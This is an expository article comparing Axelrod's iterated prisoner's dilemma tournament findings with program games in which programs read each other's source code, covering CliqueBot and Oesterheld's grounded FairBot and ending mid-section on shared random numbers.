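# What iterated prisoner's dilemma tournaments teach about designing transparent cooperative programs

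## What changes when players read each other's code instead of meeting again?

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and it has become the standard model of how self-interest can leave everyone worse off.

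Researchers have found two ways to make cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma. One is to have the same two players meet repeatedly, so that defecting in one round can lower a player's score in later rounds. The best-known work of this kind is a pair of computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, which he used to develop advice on how to play well. The other is to have the players meet only once, but make them computer programs that can read each other's source code before acting. Axelrod's advice is mostly about how to respond to the other player's earlier moves, so it is unclear how much it helps a program that moves only once.

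### The single game

Axelrod's payoffs have become customary:

| Your payoff | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 (reward, R) | 0 (sucker's payoff, S) |
| You defect | 5 (temptation, T) | 1 (punishment, P) |

If the other player cooperates, defecting scores 5 points and cooperating scores 3. If the other player defects, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. Defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning it scores higher in both cases, so a player doesn't need to guess what the other will do. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

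Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives two further arguments for defecting. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Defection also has the better worst case, since it guarantees a payoff of at least 1.

### Meeting again

Repeating the game a known number of times does not help the players cooperate. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both players defect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Axelrod gives this argument in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Repetition can sustain cooperation only if the players don't know which round will be the last.

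The usual model represents the chance of meeting again with a single number, δ, the probability that the game continues after each round. The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds when δ is 1/2 and ten when δ is 0.9.

The bluntest strategy that exploits this is grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. Suppose both players use it. Each collects R in every round, for an expected total of R/(1 − δ). A player who defects collects T once and then faces permanent defection, to which the best answer is to defect as well, for P in every later round. The expected total is T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

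R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

At δ = 1/2, the player is indifferent, because cooperating earns 6 points and defecting earns 5 + 1 = 6. At δ = 0.9, cooperating earns 30 points and defecting earns 14. Waiting a few rounds before defecting doesn't change the comparison, because the player faces the same choice in every round until someone defects.

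Axelrod's tournaments made famous a milder strategy, Tit for Tat, which the psychologist Anatol Rapoport entered and which won both times. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. An opponent who defects once and then returns to cooperating gets 5 and then 0, instead of the 3 and 3 from steady cooperation. Since the second round happens only with probability δ, the opponent gains nothing by defecting once when 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, that is, when δ ≥ 2/3. Defecting permanently gains nothing when δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as against grim trigger. Because Tit for Tat is more lenient than grim trigger, it deters a self-interested opponent only if the game is likely to last somewhat longer.

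Axelrod attributed Tit for Tat's success to four properties. He explained the role of each in a passage that the game theorist Ken Binmore quotes in his review of Axelrod's later book *The Complexity of Cooperation*.

- A nice strategy is never the first to defect. This keeps it out of trouble it did not need to get into.
- A retaliatory strategy answers an uncalled-for defection with a defection, which discourages the other player from carrying on. Axelrod stresses speed. He had started the project believing that one should be slow to anger, and came to think that a late response risks teaching the other player that defection pays.
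- A forgiving strategy goes back to cooperating after it has retaliated, so that one quarrel need not end mutual cooperation.
- A clear strategy behaves in a pattern that the other player can recognise and adapt to, and this draws out long-term cooperation.

Grim trigger has all of these except forgiveness. Unconditional cooperation lacks retaliation, so a player who notices can score 5 points every round by defecting.

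### Reading the other program

In a program game, the players meet only once. Each submits a program without knowing the other's. Each program then receives the other's source code as input and outputs an action, and the players collect the ordinary payoffs. If the players submit p and q, the first player's action is p(q) and the second's is q(p). The rules must also ensure that every program stops. Howard limits running time or the number of program steps, while Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) uses a small programming language without loops, so every program halts.

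A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs instead of actions, so neither player gains by submitting a different program. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, suggest that games in which players submit programs can model dealings between AI agents, between institutions that are transparent to each other, and between parties who can make commitments.

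Preston McAfee worked out the idea in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. Howard reached the same result independently and learned of McAfee's article only when his own was about to go to print. Howard credits the underlying idea to Binmore, who had proposed studying players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads (a Gödel number encodes a program's whole text as a single number). Ariel Rubinstein took up the setting in *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), and Tennenholtz named the equilibrium concept and defined it formally. Later writers often leave out part of this history. For example, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2011), in *Program equilibrium*, credit Howard with introducing the concept and Tennenholtz with formalising it further.

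Howard considers two other programs before arriving at a cooperative one. The first simulates the opponent and picks the best reply to what it will do. If the opponent's program does the same, neither program ever finishes, because each simulation contains another. The second program simply defects. Defection is the best reply to either action, so simulating the opponent seems pointless.

The dominance argument for defecting assumes that the other player's action stays the same whether a player cooperates or defects. In a program game, an author can treat the other player's program as fixed, but not its action, because that action may depend on the code the author submits. Replacing a cooperating program with a defecting one may therefore change the other program's move.

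The simplest program to take advantage of this compares texts:

*If the opponent's source code is identical to this program's source code, cooperate; otherwise defect.*

Howard called this program MIRROR, but it is now usually called CliqueBot. Its simplest rivals are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects, whatever code they read. The table gives the payoff to whoever wrote the program in each row.

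| | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium because neither author can gain by submitting a different program. If both submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one submits any other text, the comparison fails and CliqueBot defects, so that author gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. This is Tennenholtz's entire proof that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

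This proof uses neither δ nor T. Against grim trigger, a defector collects the temptation payoff T once before being punished, so a larger T requires a longer expected game. If T were 100 instead of 5, grim trigger's threshold for δ would rise from 1/2 to 97/99. The check for CliqueBot would not change, because the other program always defects against an author who deviates from CliqueBot, so that author never collects T. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that CliqueBot is unexploitable for the same reason, since it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

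Two DefectBots are also a program equilibrium, since no program can score more than 1 against DefectBot, so cooperation is not guaranteed. Likewise, permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of repeated play for every value of δ. CliqueBot does at least as well as DefectBot in each column of the table, but it would do worse than DefectBot against a program that cooperates only with DefectBot's exact text.

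CliqueBot's score therefore depends on which programs it plays. Howard imagined a tournament in which the players are masked, so they cannot recognise players they have met but can read one another's programs. With five copies of MIRROR and five programs that always defect, each entrant plays nine games. With Howard's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each defector scores 9 points and each MIRROR program scores 13. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the scores would be 9 and 17. He thought the result solved the single game in the same sense that Tit for Tat solves the repeated one, because a population of such programs always cooperates, and a small group of invaders does worse than the residents and dies out.

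A program cannot contain a full copy of itself, because it would have to be longer than itself, but it can still check whether its opponent's text matches its own. Tennenholtz makes this possible by giving his language built-in names for the two programs' files. Howard uses a standard trick from mathematical logic. His program consists of a set of instructions followed by a quotation of those instructions. It checks that the first part of the opponent's text matches the quotation, and that the rest is the same quotation inside quotation marks. Only a copy passes both checks, and the quotation never has to contain itself. Howard printed a working version in BASIC that runs to 37 lines. One entry in Axelrod's tournament was also designed to recognise its twin, but it had no access to the other program's code and had to rely on how that program played the first 56 moves.

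Howard's method can just as easily produce two different programs, P and Q, that recognise each other and cooperate. This is a good answer to the objection that two identical programs are really a single player and so face no dilemma. The equilibrium requires each program to identify the other, and sameness is just the easiest thing to check. Relying on it makes CliqueBot brittle, because one extra space in either program's text makes both defect.

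### What it would mean for a lesson to carry over

Axelrod's properties all describe conduct over time. For one of them to carry over to programs that play once, it must be definable without mentioning rounds and must serve the same purpose as in repeated play. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) meets a strict version of this standard for one method of translation. It turns strategies for a repeated game into programs for a single game and proves that the programs inherit properties of the original strategies.

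Axelrod called a strategy nice if it is never the first to defect. Taken literally in a one-round game, this means that a nice player always cooperates. CooperateBot would then be nice but CliqueBot would not, and every DefectBot would score 5 points against a nice player, even though niceness was supposed to keep a strategy out of trouble. A useful definition has to mention what the opponent does or would do.

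Axelrod valued clarity because it let the other player recognise a strategy's pattern and adapt to it. Making a program's source readable does not guarantee this, since an opponent can read every line of a long program and still fail to work out, in the time allowed, whether it will cooperate. Binmore doubted that cooperation required this much clarity, even in the repeated game. He argued that for cooperation to evolve, a strategy need only recognise a copy of itself, which is all CliqueBot does.

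## What did the iterated tournaments find, and has it held up?

Axelrod drew his four properties from two computer tournaments and a simulation that extended the second. Other researchers have since rerun the second tournament using its surviving code, held tens of thousands of new ones, and used machine learning to train strategies. Much of Axelrod's advice has held up fairly well, but Tit for Tat's reputation as the best strategy has not.

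### The two tournaments

For the first tournament, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He received fourteen and added Random, which cooperates or defects with equal probability. Each program played every other program, and a copy of itself, for 200 rounds. Axelrod ranked the programs by their average score per game, so the number of opponents a program outscored did not matter. Two programs score 600 each if they both always cooperate and 200 each if they both always defect. Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, came first with an average of 504.

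The eight nice entries took the top eight places, with average scores between 472 and 504. The best of the others averaged 401. Axelrod ignored defections in the last few rounds when deciding which entries were nice.

Axelrod sent a detailed analysis of these results to everyone who entered the second tournament. The tournament drew 62 entries from six countries, many of them from computer hobbyists, and he again added Random. To stop entrants from planning for a known last round, he announced that each game would have a 0.00346 chance of ending after each move. Anatol Rapoport submitted Tit for Tat again, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen entries were nice, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen. Across the whole field, niceness had a 0.58 correlation with score.

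Axelrod then simulated what would happen if people kept submitting the successful entries and dropped the failures. In each generation, an entry's share of the population grew or shrank according to its average score against the current mix. Tit for Tat led throughout, and by the fiftieth generation the bottom third had almost vanished. Harrington, the one entry in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker entries. It declined as those entries disappeared and was extinct by the thousandth generation.

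The simulation is good evidence that exploiting weak players is a poor long-term plan when weak players die out. It is weaker evidence about Tit for Tat, because no new strategies entered the population.

### The evidence for each property

Nice entries did well mainly because they did well with each other. In the first tournament, each scored about 600 points against each of the other seven. This advantage depends on how many opponents are nice, and in the second tournament 39 of the 62 entrants submitted nice programs.

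The case for retaliation came from two entries in the second tournament that tested whether they could exploit the other player. Tester defects on the first move. If the other player ever defects, it cooperates once as an apology and plays Tit for Tat from then on. Otherwise it settles into defecting every other move. Tranquilizer establishes mutual cooperation, then defects occasionally, and does so more often if the other player doesn't retaliate. The nice entries' ranks depended largely on how well they handled these two, which themselves finished only 27th (Tranquilizer) and 46th (Tester).

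Axelrod's evidence for forgiveness came from the first tournament, where Friedman, which plays grim trigger, finished seventh of the eight nice entries. A game between Tit for Tat and an entry called Joss showed how much repeated retaliation could lower both players' scores. Joss plays like Tit for Tat, except that it defects 10 percent of the time after the other player cooperates. Its first such defection, on move six, started an echo in which the two players took turns defecting. Another on move 25 started a second echo, and from then on both defected every time. Joss won 241 to 236, but steady cooperation would have given both players 600.

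It is harder to say how much a program should forgive. Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, and it came 24th. Another entry, Tester, never defected twice in a row against it, so Tit for Two Tats never retaliated. Once Tester began alternating between cooperating and defecting, it averaged 4 points a move and Tit for Two Tats averaged 1.5.

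The evidence for clarity is the thinnest. Axelrod did not measure it, and he found that short programs did no better than long ones in either tournament. The best support is probably an entry called Downing, which estimated how likely its opponent was to cooperate after each of its own moves, then chose the moves with the best expected long-run score. It initially treated opponents as unresponsive, so it always opened with two defections. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (2015), by Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman, gives the full table of scores. Against Downing, Tit for Tat scored 597 and an entry by Tideman and Chieruzzi scored 601, while the other six nice entries scored between 158 and 309. Downing could learn from Tit for Tat's responses that cooperating raised its score, which is what Axelrod meant by clarity. But forgiveness contributed too, because Downing's opening defections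 left it no chance to learn this against Friedman.

### Winning without beating anyone

Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent. The gap between two players' scores changes only in rounds when one defects and the other cooperates. Against Tit for Tat, the opponent is the first to defect alone, and Tit for Tat then defects alone when the opponent returns to cooperating. These rounds keep alternating, so the opponent finishes either level or exactly 5 points ahead.

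Tit for Tat can win a round robin without outscoring any opponent in a match. Suppose two players use Tit for Tat, a third always defects, and each plays ten rounds against each of the others. The two Tit for Tat players score 30 each against each other. Against the defector, each gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for 9 points, while the defector gets 5 + 9 = 14. The defector wins both its matches but finishes last, with 28 points to the other players' 39 each.

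| Player | Total among the three players | Total after a player that always cooperates joins |
|---|---|---|
| Each Tit for Tat player | 30 + 9 = 39 | 39 + 30 = 69 |
| Always defects | 14 + 14 = 28 | 28 + 50 = 78 |
| Always cooperates | – | 30 + 30 + 0 = 60 |

The last column shows how much the results depend on who else enters. The defector gains 50 points from one player that never retaliates, enough to move it from last place to first.

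The result of Axelrod's first tournament also depended on a single entrant, Downing. Axelrod called it a kingmaker because it and one other low-ranked program largely determined the order of the nice entries. Without Downing's games, Tit for Tat averages 498 on the printed scores, while the third-placed entry rises to 509 and wins.

The rankings also depended on Axelrod's choice to score programs by average points. Joss beat Tit for Tat by an average of 230 to 225 in their games, but across the tournament Joss averaged 304 points and Tit for Tat averaged 504. When Rapoport and colleagues ranked the same entries by matches won, Tit for Tat came last, with no wins. Points and wins were essentially uncorrelated in that tournament, and their correlation was −0.45 in a 2004 tournament with 223 programs.

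They also split the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way and had the group winners play a final. Tit for Tat won only 11 percent of these two-stage tournaments, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry won 30 percent. The eight nice programs together won 99.7 percent, so the case for niceness remained almost as strong even though the new format hurt Tit for Tat badly.

### Rerunning the second tournament

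The code for the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran programs from the second survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got all 63 running again and connected them to a modern tournament library without rewriting the strategies. Axelrod had drawn five game lengths in advance and used them for every pair of entries. He reported only four, so the researchers worked out the fifth from the average length he gave. They then ran the tournament 25,000 times to average out the entries' random choices.

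Tit for Tat had the best average score, and the original last-place entry finished last again. Forty entries changed rank, mostly by one to three places. Danny Champion's program dropped the most, from second to twelfth. Its code had a bug that kept a counter of the opponent's cooperative moves from resetting between games. The researchers fixed the bug but could not tell whether it had affected Axelrod's results.

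Tit for Tat's victory was less secure than a single tournament suggested. It won 63 percent of repeated runs, while Otto Borufsen's entry won 31 percent and seven other programs won at least once. Borufsen's program usually plays much like Tit for Tat but has extra rules for breaking out of mutual or alternating defection. Every 25 moves, it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated and starts defecting if the opponent looks random or very uncooperative.

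Knight and colleagues next asked what would have happened if Axelrod had received a few more submissions. They ran almost 79 million tournaments, adding every possible combination of one to four of 209 strategies from the library. No single newcomer ever won, and Tit for Tat won 85 percent of the tournaments with one newcomer, 72 percent with two, 61 percent with three and 75 percent with four.

This is weaker support for Tit for Tat than it sounds, because a few newcomers hardly change a field of 63. The original entrants had read about Tit for Tat's first victory, and many designed their programs to resemble it or cooperate with it. On average, the original programs cooperated 75 percent of the time. When the researchers entered all 209 newcomers at once, the best original entry, Borufsen's program, came sixteenth, and Tit for Tat finished below it. One of the researchers concluded in a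 blog post, *A new preprint*, that "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake." That seems right about Tit for Tat's first place, but results from much more varied fields suggest it is too strong about niceness.

### 45,686 tournaments

Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, objected that Axelrod had used a small, selected field and no random errors. Their study drew on 195 strategies. An earlier version, Glynatsi and Knight's *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (2020), describes the method. For each trial, a computer randomly picked between 3 and 195 strategies and a game length of up to 200 rounds. It then ran four kinds of tournament: one of fixed length, one with a chance of ending after each round, and a version of each with random errors in some moves. This produced 45,686 tournaments.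 In the fixed-length tournaments without errors, Tit for Tat typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking.

Glynatsi and colleagues' advice partly contradicts Axelrod's. He recommended being nice, reciprocating, not being envious (not trying to outscore the other player), and not being too clever. They also recommend reciprocating both cooperation and defection, and being nice when games are long and free of errors. But they accept cleverness, and they recommend being a little envious and matching the level of cooperation in the surrounding field.

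**Niceness** held up in error-free games of fixed length, where winners cooperated after every round of mutual cooperation and almost always defected after mutual defection. It failed in short games. Once the chance of ending after each round reached about 0.1, so that δ was 0.9 or less, strategies that mostly defected took the top places. Tit for Tat deters a self-interested opponent when δ is at least 2/3, but only because it retaliates. Defectors probably still won because a random selection from the library includes strategies that don't retaliate, and defecting against those scores more however long the game lasts. The study also drew the chance of ending uniformly from 0 to 1, so half of these tournaments had games averaging two rounds or fewer. Its finding that winners cooperated less than 10 percent of the time in games of uncertain length is therefore weak evidence about long relationships.

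**Envy** helped in moderation. Glynatsi and Knight measured how closely each strategy's play resembled that of a zero-determinant strategy, which forces a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs and can give its player the larger share. In error-free games of fixed length, strategies with a closer resemblance tended to rank better (correlation 0.47). This correlation falls far short of showing that a player should try to win every match.

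**Simplicity** brought no clear advantage. Most of the top strategies in these tournaments were complicated. But a strategy's rank had almost no correlation with how much of a game it remembered or whether it made random choices. Complexity seems harmless rather than useful in itself, which fits Axelrod's finding about program length.

### Strategies trained by machine learning

Most of the complicated winners came from *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017). The researchers trained these strategies rather than designing them by hand. They started with general forms, such as lookup tables, small neural networks and finite-state machines (which keep track of a current state and change it after each round). Training algorithms then adjusted these to score as many points as possible against the strategies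 in the library.

The most successful strategy was a lookup table with 64 entries. It chooses each move based on the opponent's first two moves, the opponent's last two moves and its own last two moves. Because it uses the opponent's first two moves throughout the game, it can keep treating opponents differently according to how they opened.

In a tournament of 176 strategies with 200 rounds per game, repeated 50,000 times, trained strategies took the top eleven places. Tit for Tat never won the tournament. The top strategies were never the first to defect, but they retaliated quickly and took advantage of weaker opponents. None of the fifteen highest scorers ever outscored more than 60 of its 175 opponents in individual matches, while a strategy that always defects outscored about 162.

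These strategies had an advantage because they trained against many of the opponents they later played. Their ranking shows how much a player can gain by fitting its play to a known field, but it is weaker evidence of how they would do against unfamiliar opponents. Training rewarded only points, yet it produced strategies that never defect first. Niceness is therefore the tournament finding that depends least on Axelrod's particular entrants, at least in long games without errors. Retaliation has held up too, since the trained strategies also punish defection. However, the best amount of forgiveness changed between Axelrod's two tournaments, and Tit for Tat's first place depended on a field that suited it.

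### Entrants that recognised each other

A 2004 tournament marking the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's allowed multiple entries, and a team from the University of Southampton submitted 60 programs, about a quarter of the total. The team's programs opened with a prearranged sequence of moves. When two of them recognised the sequence, one could cooperate while the other defected, giving the defector 5 points a round. Glynatsi and Knight report that the team's entries took the top three places. Critics objected that this strategy broke the spirit of a game in which the two prisoners cannot communicate.

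The plan worked because the team cared only about its best-placed programs. In a program game where each author wants points for their own program, nobody would choose to submit the one that gets 0. But programs can also use recognition to cooperate with their own kind, without anyone designing them to. Harper and colleagues trained some strategies to take over a simulated population in which high scorers are more likely to leave copies, and two of these strategies developed their own opening signals. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) examines this kind of competition between all pairs of 164 strategies. The results fit Binmore's view that recognising a copy of oneself is what matters for cooperation to evolve.

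CliqueBot does the same job by reading source code, which avoids two weaknesses of signalling through moves. First, the signal uses up scored rounds and usually has to include some defections, because otherwise any nice strategy would give it by accident. Second, a rival who learns the sequence can play it and then defect. An impostor cannot do this to CliqueBot, because the text CliqueBot checks also determines the other program's move.

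## Can Tit for Tat be turned into a program for a single game?

CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so two people who want their programs to cooperate have to agree on every character of the source code beforehand. Tit for Tat needs no such agreement, because it responds to what the other player does. In a single game, a program has no earlier moves to respond to, but it can run the opponent's source code and respond to the result.

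The simplest program of this kind runs the opponent's program, with its own source code as the input, and copies the resulting action. In *49*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan 2026), Oesterheld points out that this would work if one player submitted the copying program first, because the other player would then do best to submit a program that cooperates. But if both players submit the copying program, neither program ever finishes, because the first has to run the second, which has to run the first again, and so on. Howard's best-reply program failed for the same reason.

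### A random way out

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld solves this problem with a program he calls εGroundedFairBot, or grounded FairBot for short:

*With probability ε, cooperate. Otherwise, run the opponent's program on this program's source code and copy its action.*

Here ε is a small number, such as 0.05. Suppose Alice and Bob both submit this program. Each time either program runs, it draws a random number between 0 and 1, and it cooperates outright if the number is below 0.05. Alice's move might come about like this:

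1. Alice's program draws 0.62, so it runs Bob's program.
2. The simulated copy of Bob's program draws 0.31, so it runs Alice's program.
3. The simulated copy of Alice's program draws 0.02, so it cooperates without running anything.
4. The copy of Bob's program copies this action and cooperates, and so does Alice's real program.

Bob's real program starts a separate chain of simulations with its own random numbers. His chain may differ in length from Alice's, but it also ends with a program that cooperates outright. Every program above that one copies it, so both players cooperate.

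A chain has exactly k simulations with probability (1 − ε)ᵏε, since the program must simulate k times in a row and then stop. This is a geometric distribution with an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations. For ε = 0.05, the average is 19 simulations, or 20 program runs (1/ε) including the real one. Only about 0.6 percent of chains take more than 100 runs at this ε, and the probability that a chain never ends is zero.

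### The repeated game inside the program

Oesterheld argues that the program closely resembles Tit for Tat. The parts match up as follows:

| Tit for Tat in a repeated game | Grounded FairBot in a single game |
|---|---|
| Cooperates in the first round | Cooperates outright with probability ε |
| Copies the opponent's move from the previous round | Copies the opponent's move in a simulation |
| Another round follows with probability δ | Another simulation follows with probability 1 − ε |
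| The game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average | The chain has 1/ε program runs on average |

The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round, and the real move to the last. In the example above, the copy of Alice's program in step 3 plays round one, the copy of Bob's program plays round two, and Alice's real program plays round three.

Players in a repeated game collect points in every round, but here only the last round is real. This doesn't change which strategies do better on average. A repeated game reaches round t with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹, and round t is the last with probability (1 − ε)ᵗ⁻¹ε. The average payoff from the last round is therefore ε times the average total from all rounds.

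Playing against DefectBot provides a check. When ε is 0.05, grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot 5 percent of the time, so DefectBot averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20 points and grounded FairBot averages 0.95. In a repeated game with δ = 0.95, a player who always defects against Tit for Tat gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round. There are 19 later rounds on average, so the defector expects 24 points in total and Tit for Tat expects 19. Multiplying these totals by 0.05 gives 1.20 and 0.95, the same as in the single game.

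### How small ε has to be

Suppose the opponent's program cooperates with probability p when it plays grounded FairBot. That probability is the same in the simulation as in the real game, because the program receives the same source code as input both times. If it randomises, though, the two moves can differ. Grounded FairBot cooperates outright with probability ε and otherwise copies a simulated move, so it cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p. With ε = 0.05, the average scores are:

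| Chance that the opponent cooperates | Chance that grounded FairBot cooperates | Opponent's score | Grounded FairBot's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.905 | 2.91 | 2.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.525 | 2.34 | 2.21 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.95 |

The opponent loses by defecting at all, but this depends on ε being small. To find the limit, let d = 1 − p be the chance that the opponent defects. The opponent's average payoff works out as

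R + d[(T − R) − (1 − ε)(R − S)] − d²(1 − ε)(T + S − R − P).

The expression in square brackets weighs up an occasional defection. With probability d, the opponent defects and gets T instead of R. With probability (1 − ε)d, the simulated opponent defects and grounded FairBot copies it, which costs a cooperating opponent R − S. The last term covers the cases where both happen. With the usual payoffs it only lowers the opponent's score, since T + S − R − P = 1. When d is small, d² is much smaller still, so the brackets decide whether a little defection pays. Full cooperation is the best reply when they contain nothing positive, which means

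1 − ε ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

Tit for Tat has the same threshold for δ, because a player who defects once against it gains T − R in that round and loses R − S in the next, which is played with probability δ.

The threshold for permanent defection carries over too. DefectBot averages 5 − 4(1 − ε) points against grounded FairBot, which is no more than 3 as long as 1 − ε is at least 1/2. When 1 − ε is between 1/2 and 2/3, DefectBot gains nothing, but a program that defects only some of the time can. If ε is 0.4, DefectBot averages 2.6 points, while a program that defects one time in six averages 3.017. The gain is tiny, but it stops mutual cooperation from being an equilibrium.

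With the usual payoffs, then, ε can be at most 1/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a temptation payoff of 4 instead of 5, which raises the limit to 2/3. The players can choose different values of ε. One of them can even set it to zero and submit the simple copying program, because the other program's outright cooperation is enough to end both chains.

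The temptation payoff T had no effect on CliqueBot, but it does affect Grounded FairBot. If T is 6 or more and the other payoffs stay the same, no ε is small enough, just as no δ below 1 is large enough for Tit for Tat. This is because Grounded FairBot checks only one simulated move, so it usually misses an occasional defection. CliqueBot defects against every program with a different text, including one that defects only occasionally.

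### What the program gains and what it costs

In return, grounded FairBot is much less brittle than CliqueBot. Neither an extra space in the opponent's code nor a complete rewrite makes a difference as long as the opponent's behaviour stays the same, so the two programmers don't need to agree on a text. Oesterheld shows that grounded FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate only when they can prove that their opponent will. CliqueBot, however, defects against grounded FairBot because their texts differ, and grounded FairBot copies the defection 95 percent of the time.

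Grounded FairBot can be exploited slightly, since it sometimes cooperates with a program that defects. It averages 5ε(1 − p) points less than its opponent, a gap of at most 0.25 points when ε is 0.05. Tit for Tat has the same weakness, because it can finish one temptation payoff behind its opponent but never ahead.

A smaller ε reduces this loss but makes the program slower:

| ε | Average program runs | DefectBot's score | Grounded FairBot's score |
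|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* writes the program in a few lines of Python and lists long running times among the program's weaknesses. Filan also finds it wasteful that two grounded FairBots simulate each other many times to reach a result that was never in doubt. Oesterheld replies in the interview that software could analyse the two programs before running them. It could draw the length of the chain directly from the geometric distribution, or determine that copying cooperation any number of times still gives cooperation, and skip the simulations. This would save time only when the software can recognise what the opponent's code does. Otherwise, the program would still have to run the full chain.

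### Turning other strategies into programs

The same method works for other strategies and other two-player games. The programmer chooses an opening move and a rule, π, for responding to the opponent's previous move. The resulting program, which Oesterheld calls εGroundedπBot, makes the opening move with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and applies π to the move it simulated. Grounded FairBot is the case where the opening move is cooperation and π is "copy".

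Oesterheld proves that programs built this way inherit properties of the original strategies. This is because a program's average payoff in the single game is ε times its strategy's payoff in the corresponding repeated game, as described above. If an opponent can outscore a strategy by a certain amount in the repeated game, it can outscore the program by ε times that amount.

Programs inherit bad properties as well. Joss, a variant of Tit for Tat from Axelrod's first tournament, becomes a program that always copies simulated defections but copies simulated cooperation only 90 percent of the time. Suppose it plays grounded FairBot and both use ε = 0.05. Let x be the probability that Joss cooperates and y the probability that grounded FairBot does. Then x = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9y and y = 0.05 + 0.95x, so x ≈ 0.49 and y ≈ 0.52. A 10 percent chance of defecting reduces cooperation to about half because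 the programs copy each simulated defection up the chain of simulations. Joss averages 2.33 points and grounded FairBot 2.20, so Joss beats its opponent but scores less than it would by cooperating, as it did in Axelrod's tournament.

The method's main limit is that π can depend only on the opponent's last move. This rules out many of the strategies from the tournaments:

- Grim trigger needs to know whether the opponent has ever defected.
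- Tit for Two Tats needs the opponent's last two moves.
- Win-stay, lose-switch repeats its own last move if the opponent cooperated and changes it if the opponent defected, so it needs to know what it did itself.
- The lookup table that won the tournament of 176 strategies uses six earlier moves.

Running more simulations brings back the problem of programs that never finish. Cooper and colleagues analyze the case where each program stops outright with probability ε and otherwise runs two simulations. The expected number of simulations is 2(1 − ε) at the first level, 4(1 − ε)² at the second, and so on. If ε is below 1/2, the simulations multiply faster than they end, and the program finishes with probability at most ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5 percent when ε = 0.05.

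### A third player

The limit of one simulation is also a problem in three-player games, where a program has two opponents to check, but simulating one of them at random is sometimes enough. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which each player can either give everyone 1 point or keep 2 points. A program that copies a randomly chosen opponent can sustain cooperation in this game if ε is at most 1/3. It doesn't matter who defected first, because the only punishment is to defect, which hurts both of the other players.

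Random checking fails when a punishment has to hit the right player. Cooper and colleagues show this with another game:

- Players 2 and 3 each choose whether to cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector 8 points and the others nothing.
- Player 1 can do nothing, or can take 3 points from player 2 and give them to player 3, or the reverse.

If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If player 2 defects alone, player 2 gets 11, a gain of 5. Player 3 can take away 3 of those points by defecting in return, which is not enough to deter player 2. If player 1 also takes away 3 points, player 2 ends up with 5, less than the 6 from cooperating.

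Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program, and the simulated program defects. Player 2's program may have defected first, or it may have been punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation. If it was punishing player 3, taking points from player 2 gives them to player 3, who defected first. Cooper and colleagues show that no way of choosing whom to simulate avoids this problem. Player 1's program needs a history that shows who defected first.

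### Sharing random numbers

Cooper and colleagues make this possible by changing where the programs get their random numbers. Each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. It can control when the programs it simulates stop by choosing which numbers to pass to them.

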